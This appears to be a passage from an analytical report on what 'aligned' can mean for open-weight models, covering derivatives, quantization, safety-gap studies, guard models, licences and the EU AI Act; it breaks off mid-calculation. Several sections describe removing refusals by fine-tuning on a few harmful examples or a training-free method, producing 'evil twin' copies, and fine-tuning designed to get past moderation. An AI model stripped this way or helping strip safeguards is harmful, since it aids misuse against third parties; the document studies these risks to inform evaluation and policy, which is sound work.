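A developer's claim about how a model behaves by default has to refer to a particular file, and a popular model soon exists as many files. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, in August 2026. It offers both the full model and *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a version compressed for ordinary computers. Compression can weaken the protections trained into a model, so a careful developer would say which version it tested, or test both.

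People also copy the descriptions along with the files. A user called arpecious offers a model named *Optime 30B* on a page that repeats the opening of Meta's Muse Glimmer card and still lists Meta's laboratory as the author. arpecious may have changed the weights or only the name. Either way, someone who found that page first could easily take Meta's account of Muse Glimmer for an account of Optime. Meta can't prevent this by keeping its own card accurate, because it can't stop people from attaching the card to something else.

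Developers can also avoid describing a base model by not publishing one. OpenAI introduces the two gpt-oss models as reasoning models, meaning that both have had post-training, and lists no base model with them. The PyTorch team mentions that Muse Spark Open shares its base with Muse Spark 1.3, but Meta's release post offers only the finished model. As a result, neither company has to say whether a base model could be called "safe".

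### Five questions, and how the wording has changed

The three developers' answers on their newest open models differ most on retraining and on who should add safeguards.

| Question | Kimi K3.1 Pro (24 October 2026) | Muse Spark Open (15 October 2026) | gpt-oss (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer call it "aligned" or "safe", and which version? | Neither, in the announcement as The Indian Express reported it; Moonshot claims reduced hacking ability | "Strong safeguards" and "a top open source choice for safety", for the released model after post-training | Follows OpenAI's safety policies "by default", for the released models after post-training |
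| Does the developer mention that others may retrain it? | The licence permits it | Yes, as a feature | Yes, as a feature and a threat |
| Whom does the developer ask to add safeguards? | No statement in The Indian Express's account | No statement in the release post | Developers and enterprises, "in some contexts" |
| Did the developer test changed copies? | It compared its own versions with and without filtering | No statement in the release post | Yes, copies that OpenAI retrained for harm |
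| Does the developer offer a base model? | No statement in The Indian Express's account | None in the release post; PyTorch says it shares a base with Muse Spark 1.3 | None listed beside the two released models |

Between August 2025 and October 2026, developers shifted their emphasis from what deployers should add to what they themselves had changed before release. OpenAI had already filtered its pretraining data and trained its models to refuse some requests. But Meta advertised extra training specifically for a model without guardrails, and Moonshot advertised that it had deliberately reduced its model's skill. These are three companies with different models to sell, so it would be rash to call this an industry trend.

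When Meta released Muse Glimmer, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used "safety" in yet another way, writing of "balance of power as the foundation of safety", according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. On this view, people are safer when power is spread widely, and giving many people strong models presumably helps spread it. That may be a reason to publish weights, but it isn't a claim about how Muse Glimmer behaves, since a model that refused nothing might serve a balance of power just as well.

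Moonshot offers the best evidence of a change within one company. It launched K3 as its most capable model, and a few months later it said K3.1 Pro was worse at hacking than it could have been. The American and British tests of K3 may have contributed to this change. The week before the announcement, China also proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware. Moonshot could hardly have filtered its data, trained the model and tested it in a week, so the proposal probably didn't cause the filtering, though it may have made Moonshot keener to talk about it.

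## The view that "aligned" describes the model as shipped

On the narrowest reading, a developer who calls an open model aligned is describing only the weights as released. Changing the weights produces a different model, which the claim doesn't cover. Hardly anyone defends this view explicitly. Developers mostly imply it by publishing safety scores for the released file and none for altered copies. OpenAI comes close to stating it in the gpt-oss card, where it notes that the results "describe the default performance" of the models unless marked otherwise. But OpenAI also tested copies that it had retrained for harm, so it evidently doesn't think that describing the released file is enough.

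### Why a changed model is a different model

Suppose an engine maker publishes a figure for how much soot its engine gives off. A garage then rebuilds the engine, and it gives off more. The maker's figure is still true, because it described the engine that left the factory.

A developer that has tested a model's released weights has results for those weights only, and would be guessing if it vouched for the weights of a derivative model.

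Developers also can't test every derivative of a popular open model. By the summer of 2026, people had published 151,448 models based on Alibaba's Qwen family and were adding 180 to 210 a day, according to figures Constellation Research took from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If "aligned" had to cover all the derivatives, no developer of a popular open model could honestly use the word, however well it had trained its own model.

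Small changes are awkward for this argument. Taken strictly, it implies that altering one weight in the tenth decimal place produces a new model about which nobody knows anything, which is silly. Compression is the case that comes up in practice. A simple method rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of some step s:

ŵ = s · round(w / s)

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing s, so nearly all the weights move, but none by more than s/2. The person quantizing the model wants it to behave as it did before, while someone who fine-tunes it moves the weights in whatever direction changes its behaviour.

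Researchers who count models disagree about which copies are derivatives. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open-model use, counts fine-tuned copies but not those merely repackaged to run on a home computer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts compressed copies too, and considers it equally valid to credit a download of an adapted model to whoever adapted it or to the maker of the original. A developer can share credit for popularity without having tested anything. But a developer that cites thousands of derivatives as proof of its influence will find it awkward to deny any connection to them.

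The view is most plausible if an alignment claim applies only to the exact file shipped and counts merely as evidence about near copies. That evidence is stronger when whoever made the copy was trying to preserve the model's behaviour than when they were trying to change it.

### What a narrow claim is good for

When a claim is about one file, it is easy to tell exactly what the claim refers to. The gpt-oss-20b file is 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, so someone with a good laptop can test the exact weights that OpenAI released. Outsiders can't do this with a hosted model. The company can replace the model overnight, and last month's test may then describe a model that nobody outside the company can still use.

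A claim about the model as shipped can also be much more informative than the word "aligned". On OpenAI's harder set of forbidden requests, gpt-oss-20b avoided unsafe answers in 95% of conversations about extremism but in only 74% of those about violent wrongdoing. The larger gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released the same day after similar training, avoided them in 82% of conversations about violent wrongdoing. Separate claims about each file can include these differences, which calling both files "aligned" would hide.

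The claim also needs a date, even though the weights never change. Against jailbreaks known in August 2025, gpt-oss-20b avoided unsafe answers 96 to 98% of the time. If someone has since found a better jailbreak, that figure is still accurate for the original test but is a poor guide to how the model will hold up today.

Refusing to call any open model "aligned" would also give a company that spent months training and testing its model the same label as one that did neither. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports large disparities in developers' safety practices and points out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Downloaders need some way to tell these companies apart, but a narrower term such as "trained to refuse" might be enough. A developer has a better case for "aligned" if it has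 also tested whether the model follows its operator's intentions and behaves honestly.

Default behaviour matters too, because it is what people get if they don't modify the model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that where a developer keeps its data and code private, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream". It also reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face. Bad default behaviour in one of those models could therefore reach many people without anyone retraining it.

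### How much use is of unchanged copies

Nobody seems to have measured this, but Longpre and colleagues come closest. They examined 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which accounted for about half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Models fine-tuned from another model received 21% of the downloads, models made by continuing another's pretraining received 16%, and compressed models received 4%. That leaves at most 59% for models that weren't derived from another.

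But 59% is an imperfect measure of how many people run a developer's model unchanged. Longpre and colleagues count a company's own chat model as derived if the company trained it from its own base model, so the true share could be higher. The sample also includes image and speech models. And downloads are only a rough guide to use. Lambert and Brand note that a company can download a model once and then run a large service from its own copy, while automated software downloads small models repeatedly. Someone can also download the original and retrain it in private, and the download would still count as an unchanged model.

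The number of derivatives is even less helpful. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026), so many of those 151,448 Qwen derivatives may have almost no users.

Compressed copies are a bigger problem for the view, because a lot of people run them. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage models, often by compressing them, accounted for over 22% of downloads in the latest year they studied. *Darwin Family* (2026), which introduces a small family of open models, reports that by April 2026 the family's official files had been downloaded about 33,000 times and other people's versions, mostly compressed, about 64,000 times. An alignment claim that covered only the official files would have left out two thirds of those downloads.

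People also seem to treat a compressed copy as the same model. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular on Hugging Face, found that having a compressed version was linked much more strongly to few likes than to few downloads. One interpretation it offers is that people download these versions as a convenient way to run a model they already know. If so, they will probably assume the original's safety results apply to the compressed version too.

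### One file, four holders

Take gpt-oss-20b again, and suppose that four people download it.

Suppose a small company puts the model into a chat application without changing the weights. OpenAI's results, including the poor ones, apply almost directly because the company is running the weights that OpenAI measured, though its own system prompt may shift the figures somewhat. When users tried to trick the model into saying a phrase that an app's developer had forbidden, it resisted 66% of the time, compared with 91% for o4-mini. The company can read this before launch and decide not to rely on such rules.

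A clinic fine-tunes the model on its own records so that it writes notes in the house style. It may have been encouraged by OpenAI's health results, where gpt-oss-20b scored 42.5% on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, and gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%. These are now scores for the model the clinic started with. Its own version may be better at notes and worse at refusing, or worse at both. OpenAI's claim still tells the clinic what to test again, but it can't tell the clinic how the tests will come out. (If the clinic uses the model for diagnosis, it had already left the uses OpenAI intended before it changed a single weight.)

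Suppose a hobbyist wants to run the model on a phone. The file is too big for most phones, so the hobbyist compresses it to about three bits per weight, which shrinks it to roughly 7.8 GB. OpenAI had already compressed over 90% of the weights to 4.25 bits each during post-training, so the model learned its refusals in compressed form, but not compressed this far. OpenAI's scores are a sensible first guess for the phone version, and a few dozen test questions would show whether that guess is badly wrong.

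The last person removes the refusals on purpose, so OpenAI's claim about what the model refuses is no guide to this copy. The person who made the copy knows that, but someone who later finds it under a familiar name may not. Such copies are common. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. If OpenAI's narrow claim names an exact file, careful downloaders can still protect themselves by checking whether they have that file and ignoring the scores if they don't.

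### Has the clinic done anything wrong?

The clinic meant no harm, but its model may now answer requests that the original would have refused. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss such changes. The clinic's staff don't think of themselves as AI developers. They think they got an assistant and taught it how they write notes, so telling them that the clinic is now the maker of a different model sounds like a legal technicality.

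A defender of the view can reply that a precise claim is more useful to the clinic than a general assurance that the model is aligned, because the clinic can test its own version against it. The clinic can put the same requests to the original model and to its own version and compare the results. If the original refused 95 out of 100 and the clinic's version refuses 70, the clinic learns about the drop before any patient uses the model.

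This reply is partly right, but it assumes that the clinic can get suitable test questions and knows to use them. Testing also can't find damage in areas the questions don't cover. The view therefore requires the developer to warn people that its results no longer apply once they retrain the model. A developer that invites users to fine-tune but leaves out the warning can't fairly defend itself with the argument from identity when something goes wrong, because even though the clinic's model is a different model, the developer was the one in a position to know that this mattered.

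### What people hear in the word "aligned"

The other objection is that readers take "aligned" as a promise about future behavior. Someone who calls a friend honest is describing how the friend has behaved and also predicting how the friend will behave. Developers also tend to describe their models in release announcements, just as they give up control of the weights, when people want to know what will happen next.

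A developer can state exactly what an alignment claim covers. For example, it could write that the released weights, tested in August 2025, avoided unsafe answers in 74% of difficult conversations about violent wrongdoing, and that the claim doesn't cover altered copies. Car crash ratings are limited in the same way. They describe the car as built, and buyers don't expect them to hold after someone removes the airbags.

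That reply is adequate for people who choose which model to run, but much weaker for everyone else. Cars without airbags mainly endanger the people inside them, whereas an altered model can harm people who never downloaded it. If criminals use a copy with its safeguards removed to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital, it doesn't help the hospital that the original would have refused. A developer can hold the narrow view honestly by writing "as released" next to "aligned", but it would still not have said whether releasing the model was safe.

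## The view that the claim must cover what others can make of the model

On a wider view of alignment claims, a developer who publishes a model's weights must answer for altered copies as well as the original. Publishing the weights in effect publishes every model that others can cheaply make from them, so the developer can call the release aligned only if those models are aligned too.

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, researchers at FAR.AI describe fine-tuning models until they gave detailed answers to harmful requests of any kind. They conclude that, until someone finds safeguards that withstand such tampering, companies and policymakers should think of releasing any fine-tunable model as "simultaneously releasing its evil twin". The twin is as capable as the original and will help with any harm within its abilities.

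### Why a cheap change counts against the original

The case for this view is that the developer has paid for almost everything in a harmful copy of its model. Nearly everyone who would want a leading model for crime is too poor to train one, but removing the safeguards from a public model is far cheaper. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Fine-tuning a very large model would cost more, but still a tiny fraction of what the developer spent.

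An engine maker can reasonably disclaim responsibility for an engine that a garage spent a month rebuilding. Its case is much weaker if anyone can make the same change in five minutes with a screwdriver, and the maker knows that people do. Similarly, Britain's Firearms Act 1982 treats an imitation gun as a firearm if someone with no special skill could convert it using ordinary household tools. The Act has to specify the skill and the tools because a good machinist could make a gun out of almost any piece of steel.

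Developers also know that people make these changes. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper reports 7,000 open models with deliberately removed safeguards. Rosati and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* that a model is unsafe if people can easily remove its safeguards, however well it behaves in normal use. They call this the "vulnerability argument" and apply it to both published and stolen weights.

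### The most that a capable holder could extract

Tse and colleagues turn the argument into a rule for assessing models. They accept that a company can judge a hosted model as it will run, but they want the developer of an open-weight model to judge what a well-resourced holder could get out of it through fine-tuning, which they call the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment. Under this rule, an open model can be too dangerous to release even if a hosted model with the same test scores would be acceptable.

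How much a holder could extract depends on the kind of holder, and Tse and colleagues distinguish four. Ordinary users don't change the weights, but they may use jailbreaks that others have published. Skilled developers have the computing power of one machine and can fine-tune with public tools. Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the model developer's.

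If one capable team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified model, everyone else can use it without repeating the work. A developer should therefore ask whether anyone with the skill to do this is also willing to share the result.

Testing against the strongest holder is prudent, even though that holder may gain the least from the release. Weaker holders are unlikely to get more out of the weights, and methods that only a large laboratory can use today may be easy in two years. But a group with resources like the developer's could perhaps train a similar model itself, so the release matters most to teams that can remove a model's safeguards but could not have trained one, and to everyone who downloads their work.

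### The claim with a budget

The difference between the two views is easier to see in symbols. The claim about the model as shipped is

A(θ) ≥ a

Here θ is the full set of released weights, and A is a score for how aligned a model is, such as the share of forbidden requests that it declines. The small a is the pass mark, perhaps 0.95. The wider claim is

A(θ′) ≥ a for every θ′ that someone can reach from θ at cost b or less

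The symbol θ′ stands for any altered set of weights. The budget b is the most money, computing power, training examples or working hours that the person altering the weights can use.

Whether the wider claim is true depends largely on b. If b is zero, nobody can change anything, and the wider claim is the same as the claim about the model as shipped. Raising b puts more altered models within the budget and removes none, so the worst score among them can only stay the same or fall. If b covers the cost of training the model from scratch, someone who has the weights can replace all of them, and no developer could promise anything about the result. Somewhere in between is the smallest budget that lets someone push the score below a. The wider claim is true for smaller budgets and false for larger ones. So two people can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it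 is aligned, because they have different budgets in mind.

Rosati and colleagues proposed an early version of this claim. They measure harmfulness instead of alignment, so a model passes if its score stays below a limit, and they count the attacker's budget in training steps. A model has "strong resistance" if no amount of harmful training pushes it over the limit, and "weak resistance" if getting there takes more steps than the budget allows. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best achieve weak resistance by making attacks take more training.

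A developer could make harmful training harder by damaging the model so badly that nobody can teach it anything, so Rosati and colleagues add further conditions. The protected model must remain about as good at harmless tasks as before. The protection must also work against harmful examples that the developer never saw. Ideally, people who have the weights can still train the model for harmless purposes. Otherwise, a clinic that only wanted the model to write better notes would have an innocent reason to break the protection.

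The wider claim also depends on which sense of "aligned" A measures. The evil twin fails a test of refusals but may easily pass a test of obedience to its operator. The wider view is convincing mainly for refusals and other protections against misuse. It is harder to apply to values such as honesty, since few people who modify a model for criminal use would want it to lie to them.

### The safety gap

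The safety gap is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate it from two tests. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. They multiply the two, because a model is of little use to an attacker if it knows the answer but refuses to give it, or agrees to help but knows nothing. The safety gap is then

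(accuracy × compliance) after removal − (accuracy × compliance) before removal

A hypothetical model answers 70% of the test questions correctly and complies with 10% of dangerous requests, so its score is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. After someone removes its safeguards, accuracy falls to 68% and compliance rises to 95%, so the score becomes 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The gap is 0.576. Almost all of the change comes from compliance. Removing the safeguards taught the model nothing dangerous and slightly reduced what it knew.

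The real results follow the same pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at FAR.AI, fine-tuned five of Meta's Llama-3 models on just 51 harmful examples. For biology, their published figures give these results:

| Weights in the Llama-3 model | Accuracy before / after | Compliance before / after | Product before / after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.02 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.32 |
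| 3 billion | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.70 | 0.02 / 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.78 | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.68 | 0.65 |

In tests of the released files, the largest model was about as safe as the smallest, but without safeguards its danger score is twice as high. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between a model's scores with and without safeguards widens with size. The model with 70 billion weights is an exception. Its gap is smaller than that of the model with 8 billion because it already complied with 18% of dangerous requests as released, but it is still the more dangerous of the two without safeguards.

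A developer could therefore shrink the safety gap by releasing a model that refuses less. Alibaba's smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, complied with 74% of the biology requests as released. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples made it less accurate and less compliant, which gives a gap of about −0.15. That negative gap is no reason to call the model safer than Llama. The gap measures how far a test of the released file understates the danger, but on the wider view a developer should look first at the score after removal.

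These scores are rough. Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy on questions that are harmless in themselves, because publishing dangerous questions with expert answers would be hazardous. If a stripped model is worse at dangerous requests than at these questions, the product overstates what an attacker would get. The product may also understate the danger. A second way of removing safeguards, which needs no training, brought the 70-billion-weight model's compliance to 99% and its score to 0.81. Their paper, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), acknowledges that its small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do.

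The experiments also test FAR.AI's claim that the evil twin is as capable as the original. Fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples lowered the quality of answers to trivia questions from 0.80 to 0.58 in the smallest Llama, but only from 0.97 to 0.92 in the largest. The researchers used the method without training on four of the Llamas in the table, and quality barely changed in any of them. So the claim is too strong for some twins and about right for others, and the largest models lose the least.

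An honest business can produce a bad θ′ by accident, and may then publish it. Dombrowski and colleagues also tuned the models on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals. The 8-billion-weight Llama had complied with practically none of the dangerous biology requests before this tuning, and complied with 86% of them afterwards.

### If every open model fails

Critics can object that no open model is aligned by this standard, so the word no longer helps anyone choose between models. As released, the 8-billion-weight Llama refused nearly every dangerous biology request, while a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights complied with 75% of them. After fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples, Llama complied with 73% and Qwen2.5 with 79%. If "aligned" covers whatever people can make with those examples, both models fail by similar margins. The word then no longer captures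 the difference between the released versions, which would be very useful to a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils.

Someone who holds the wider view can accept this result. If every bridge in a county fails a load test, the engineer doesn't reduce the load so that some pass. But the engineer can still report that one bridge holds ten tonnes and another holds two, while "not aligned" gives no such detail about a model.

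Hosted models may also fail this standard. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning both Llama-2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. *Jailbreak-Tuning* reports the same weakness in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If a customer can make a harmful version of a model through a company's own fine-tuning service, it seems unfair to withhold the word "aligned" only from models that people can download.

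But a company that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the examples and keep the altered weights. It can also mix in examples that promote safety, according to NTIA's *public safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency. If it detects a harmful copy, it can withdraw it, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. Detection is a weaker safeguard than withdrawal, because FAR.AI's researchers designed their method to succeed where moderation had blocked earlier attempts. Even if an attacker gets past the checks, the company can switch off the altered model, and nobody can pass it around.

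The budget b reflects this difference. To reach θ′ with a hosted model, an attacker must get past the company's checks and risk losing the account and the modified copy. If the company offers no fine-tuning, the attacker must first steal the weights. A closed model can therefore fail the wider claim too, but usually only at a much higher b.

### Naming the budget

Stating b also makes it possible to tell open models apart again. Two models might refuse equally well at release, yet someone with the weights could remove the safeguards from one for $50 and from the other for $50,000. Neither model counts as aligned if b is unlimited, but the second does if b is $10,000, so its developer gets credit for making the safeguards harder to remove.

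To matter in practice, the budget b should cover what the most determined team that would publish its work might spend, because everybody can use the same stripped copy. Ten thousand dollars is a lot for a lone amateur but not for a group that wants to be known for unlocking a famous model. Once such a group uploads its copy, anyone can download it. The wider claim can then become false at almost any budget, even though the developer's own file hasn't changed.

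Money alone is also a poor unit for measuring attacks, because computing gets cheaper and people find better methods. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing power and effort as alternatives, and note that nobody knows how much the need for suitable training data holds attackers back. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a new protection "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it", and that the protected model became more harmful when attackers trained longer or took larger steps. A developer who cites a protection like this should state which attacks it tried, how long they ran and when it ran them.

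Even then, the developer can't try every θ′. It can report only that its own team spent up to b and failed to push the score below a. In its study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI rightly asked how much further stronger methods could push the model and how easily others could apply them after release. Few developers seem ready to answer these questions. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models against their four proposed standards for evaluating open weights. Only one family's developer met all four, and most met none.

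A developer can also test whether a model would be dangerous without its refusals. The team behind Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, tests versions with the refusals removed alongside the ones it may release. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the purpose is to confirm that dangerous capabilities are absent "independently of the model alignment". If a model can't help with a weapon even without its refusals, removing them doesn't help an attacker, and b becomes what it takes to teach the model the missing skill. As with gpt-oss, that supports publishing the weights but not calling the model aligned, because a model can pass the test just by lacking the skill.

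## The view that whoever runs the model must align it

Whoever runs a model can find out who its users are, what they are allowed to do and what happens to the answers. The model usually has little of this information. Some people conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in use, including the model, and that the duty to make the system safe passes to each new operator along with the weights. On this view, a developer that calls an open model aligned is vouching for one component, much as a brake manufacturer vouches for its brakes and leaves the safety of the car to whoever builds it.

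### Why the model can't settle a request by itself

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. A car that is safe on a dry motorway may be dangerous on an icy lane, so nobody can say whether it is safe without specifying the conditions. Safety research on large language models more often looks at behaviour regardless of context, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

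The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the engineers' approach to AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). In their phishing example, an email that asks someone to open an attachment before an urgent deadline may be ordinary office business or the start of a theft, depending on what is in the attachment. The model that writes the email isn't given the attachment. It could avoid helping thieves only by refusing to write emails, which would make it useless to everyone else.

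Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ones any biologist might ask. It also arises with disinformation, since even a model that wrote only true sentences could summarise real news for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context by hand. They cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

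None of these people has to get past a refusal. A model with perfectly durable safeguards would write the same phishing email as its "evil twin", so making safeguards harder to remove would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious links. They think models should still refuse to produce material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They are mainly concerned with misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. Their argument has little bearing on whether a model is honest.

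O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they don't call refusal training useless. They disagree with O'Keefe mainly over how many dangerous requests resemble the phishing email. Probably fewer do now than in 2024, when people mostly used models to write text that they then took elsewhere. A model that carries out a whole network attack has a good deal of evidence about what the work is for. But an attacker can still claim to own the network, and the model may have no way to check.

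This argument is also not enough to show that the operator has the duty. A company that runs an email-writing service can't see the attachment either. It does have each customer's history, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judging an account after hundreds of queries is far easier than judging each query as it arrives.

Misuse is easier to detect from a customer's history than from a single request. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and that one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, the filter flags nine of the ten harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, so about eleven in twelve flags are mistakes. But a customer who sends forty harmful requests would get about 36 flags, while one who sends forty harmless requests would probably get none. Only someone who runs the model for other people can keep a record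 of each customer's flags. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

### Guard models

Meta has acted on this reasoning by publishing guard models, which do the work of a hosted service's input and output filters. The first, Llama Guard, released in December 2023, classifies a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe and identifies the kind of harm in unsafe ones. An operator can change the list of harms. In its documentation for Llama 3.1, Meta described the main model as part of a larger system and told developers not to deploy it alone. OpenAI released a similar model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, which classifies messages according to a policy that the operator writes.

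Separate guards let different operators apply different rules to the same model. A hospital might reasonably want the model to tell a nurse the fatal dose of a painkiller, while a school might not want it to tell a pupil. Guards also keep working after well-intentioned fine-tuning. If the clinic accidentally weakens its model's refusals while training it to write notes, a guard that it didn't retrain will still catch whatever it caught before.

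Tse and colleagues think guard models help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers a starting point for their own protections. They note that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass them.

### Operators who refuse the duty

The obvious objection is that a duty restrains only people who accept it or can be forced to comply. A ransomware gang won't install the guard that a school would, so the duty fails with the operators who make it necessary.

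A defender can reply that this is true of most tools. Nobody expects a hammer to prevent its own misuse, and the law punishes the person who uses one in an assault. Narayanan and Kapoor liken the search for a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, allows people to post malware and exploits for research because it believes that publication benefits security on balance, though it may restrict such material in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

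But societies that tolerate dangerous tools can usually catch those who misuse them, or count on one person doing only limited damage. Cars have number plates, and drivers have licences and insurance. A model on a private machine has no equivalent, and the damage one person can do with it grows with its capability. "Most tools can be misused" is a good defence of selling kitchen knives but not of selling explosives without checks. The reply is therefore convincing for weak models, but for strong ones it needs evidence that the harm would be tolerable.

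The duty is still useful even if it binds only respectable operators, because many people will use the largest open models through a company's service. But even a respectable company may skip safeguards that cost money or annoy customers unless a licence, a law or a hosting site requires them.

### What licences require

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 comes closest to passing on a duty. It includes an acceptable use policy that forbids military uses, weapons development and malware, among other things. The policy also forbids intentionally removing safety measures, so doing so is a breach even if nobody then uses the model for harm. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include the licence. If a holder breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the holder must then delete the model.

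The conditions in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 are commercial. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) opens by granting permission "free of charge, to any" person, wording taken from the permissive MIT licence. The licence for Moonshot's earlier K2 model used the same wording and went on to allow use "without restriction" (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*). The only condition Moonshot added for K2 was that very large businesses display the model's name (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

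For K3, Moonshot added the separate agreement for companies that sell the model as a service and take in over $20 million a year. It kept the display rule for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Companies may use K3 internally as they like, and customer-facing chatbots don't count as selling the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. That summary lists no ban on harmful uses.

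OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the files for any purpose. The permission is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to the terms, so OpenAI can't later add a safety duty to copies already in circulation. Apache does require people who redistribute changed files to say prominently that they changed them. This helps an alignment claim modestly, because if someone publishes a copy of gpt-oss with its safety training removed and obeys the licence, people who download it learn that it isn't the file OpenAI tested.

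Licence terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence forbade it. No developer seems to have sued anyone or publicly ended a licence over the removal of a model's safeguards. The person responsible may be anonymous or live in a country whose courts won't help. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights, since a machine computes them. If it doesn't, a licence may work only as a contract, which is hard to enforce against someone who got the files from a third party and never agreed to its terms.

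Commercial terms are easier to enforce because a company with $20 million in revenue is easy to find and has a reputation to protect, and the developer can make money by enforcing them. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Nearly every large company that wants to sell access to K3 therefore has to make a deal with Moonshot, which could require filters and account checks in each one. These requirements would cover the operators who serve the most people, but not private copies.

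### When EU law treats a modifier as a provider

The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open licence and publishes the weights along with details of the architecture and use. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then also assess and reduce that risk.

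In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interpreted the exemption narrowly. A developer doesn't qualify if it charges for the model, or if its licence limits the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. By that standard, Meta's licence for Llama and Moonshot's for K3 would both fail on their commercial conditions alone, even though anyone can download the models.

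Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. According to Tse and colleagues, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold in the 2025 guidelines is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

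To see whether cheap removal of safeguards would reach that threshold, take the largest Llama from the safety-gap experiments, with 405 billion weights. Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For the original this gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. FAR.AI's researchers removed the safeguards with 51 examples. Suppose that each example was 500 tokens long and that training went through the set ten times, which makes 255,000 tokens.

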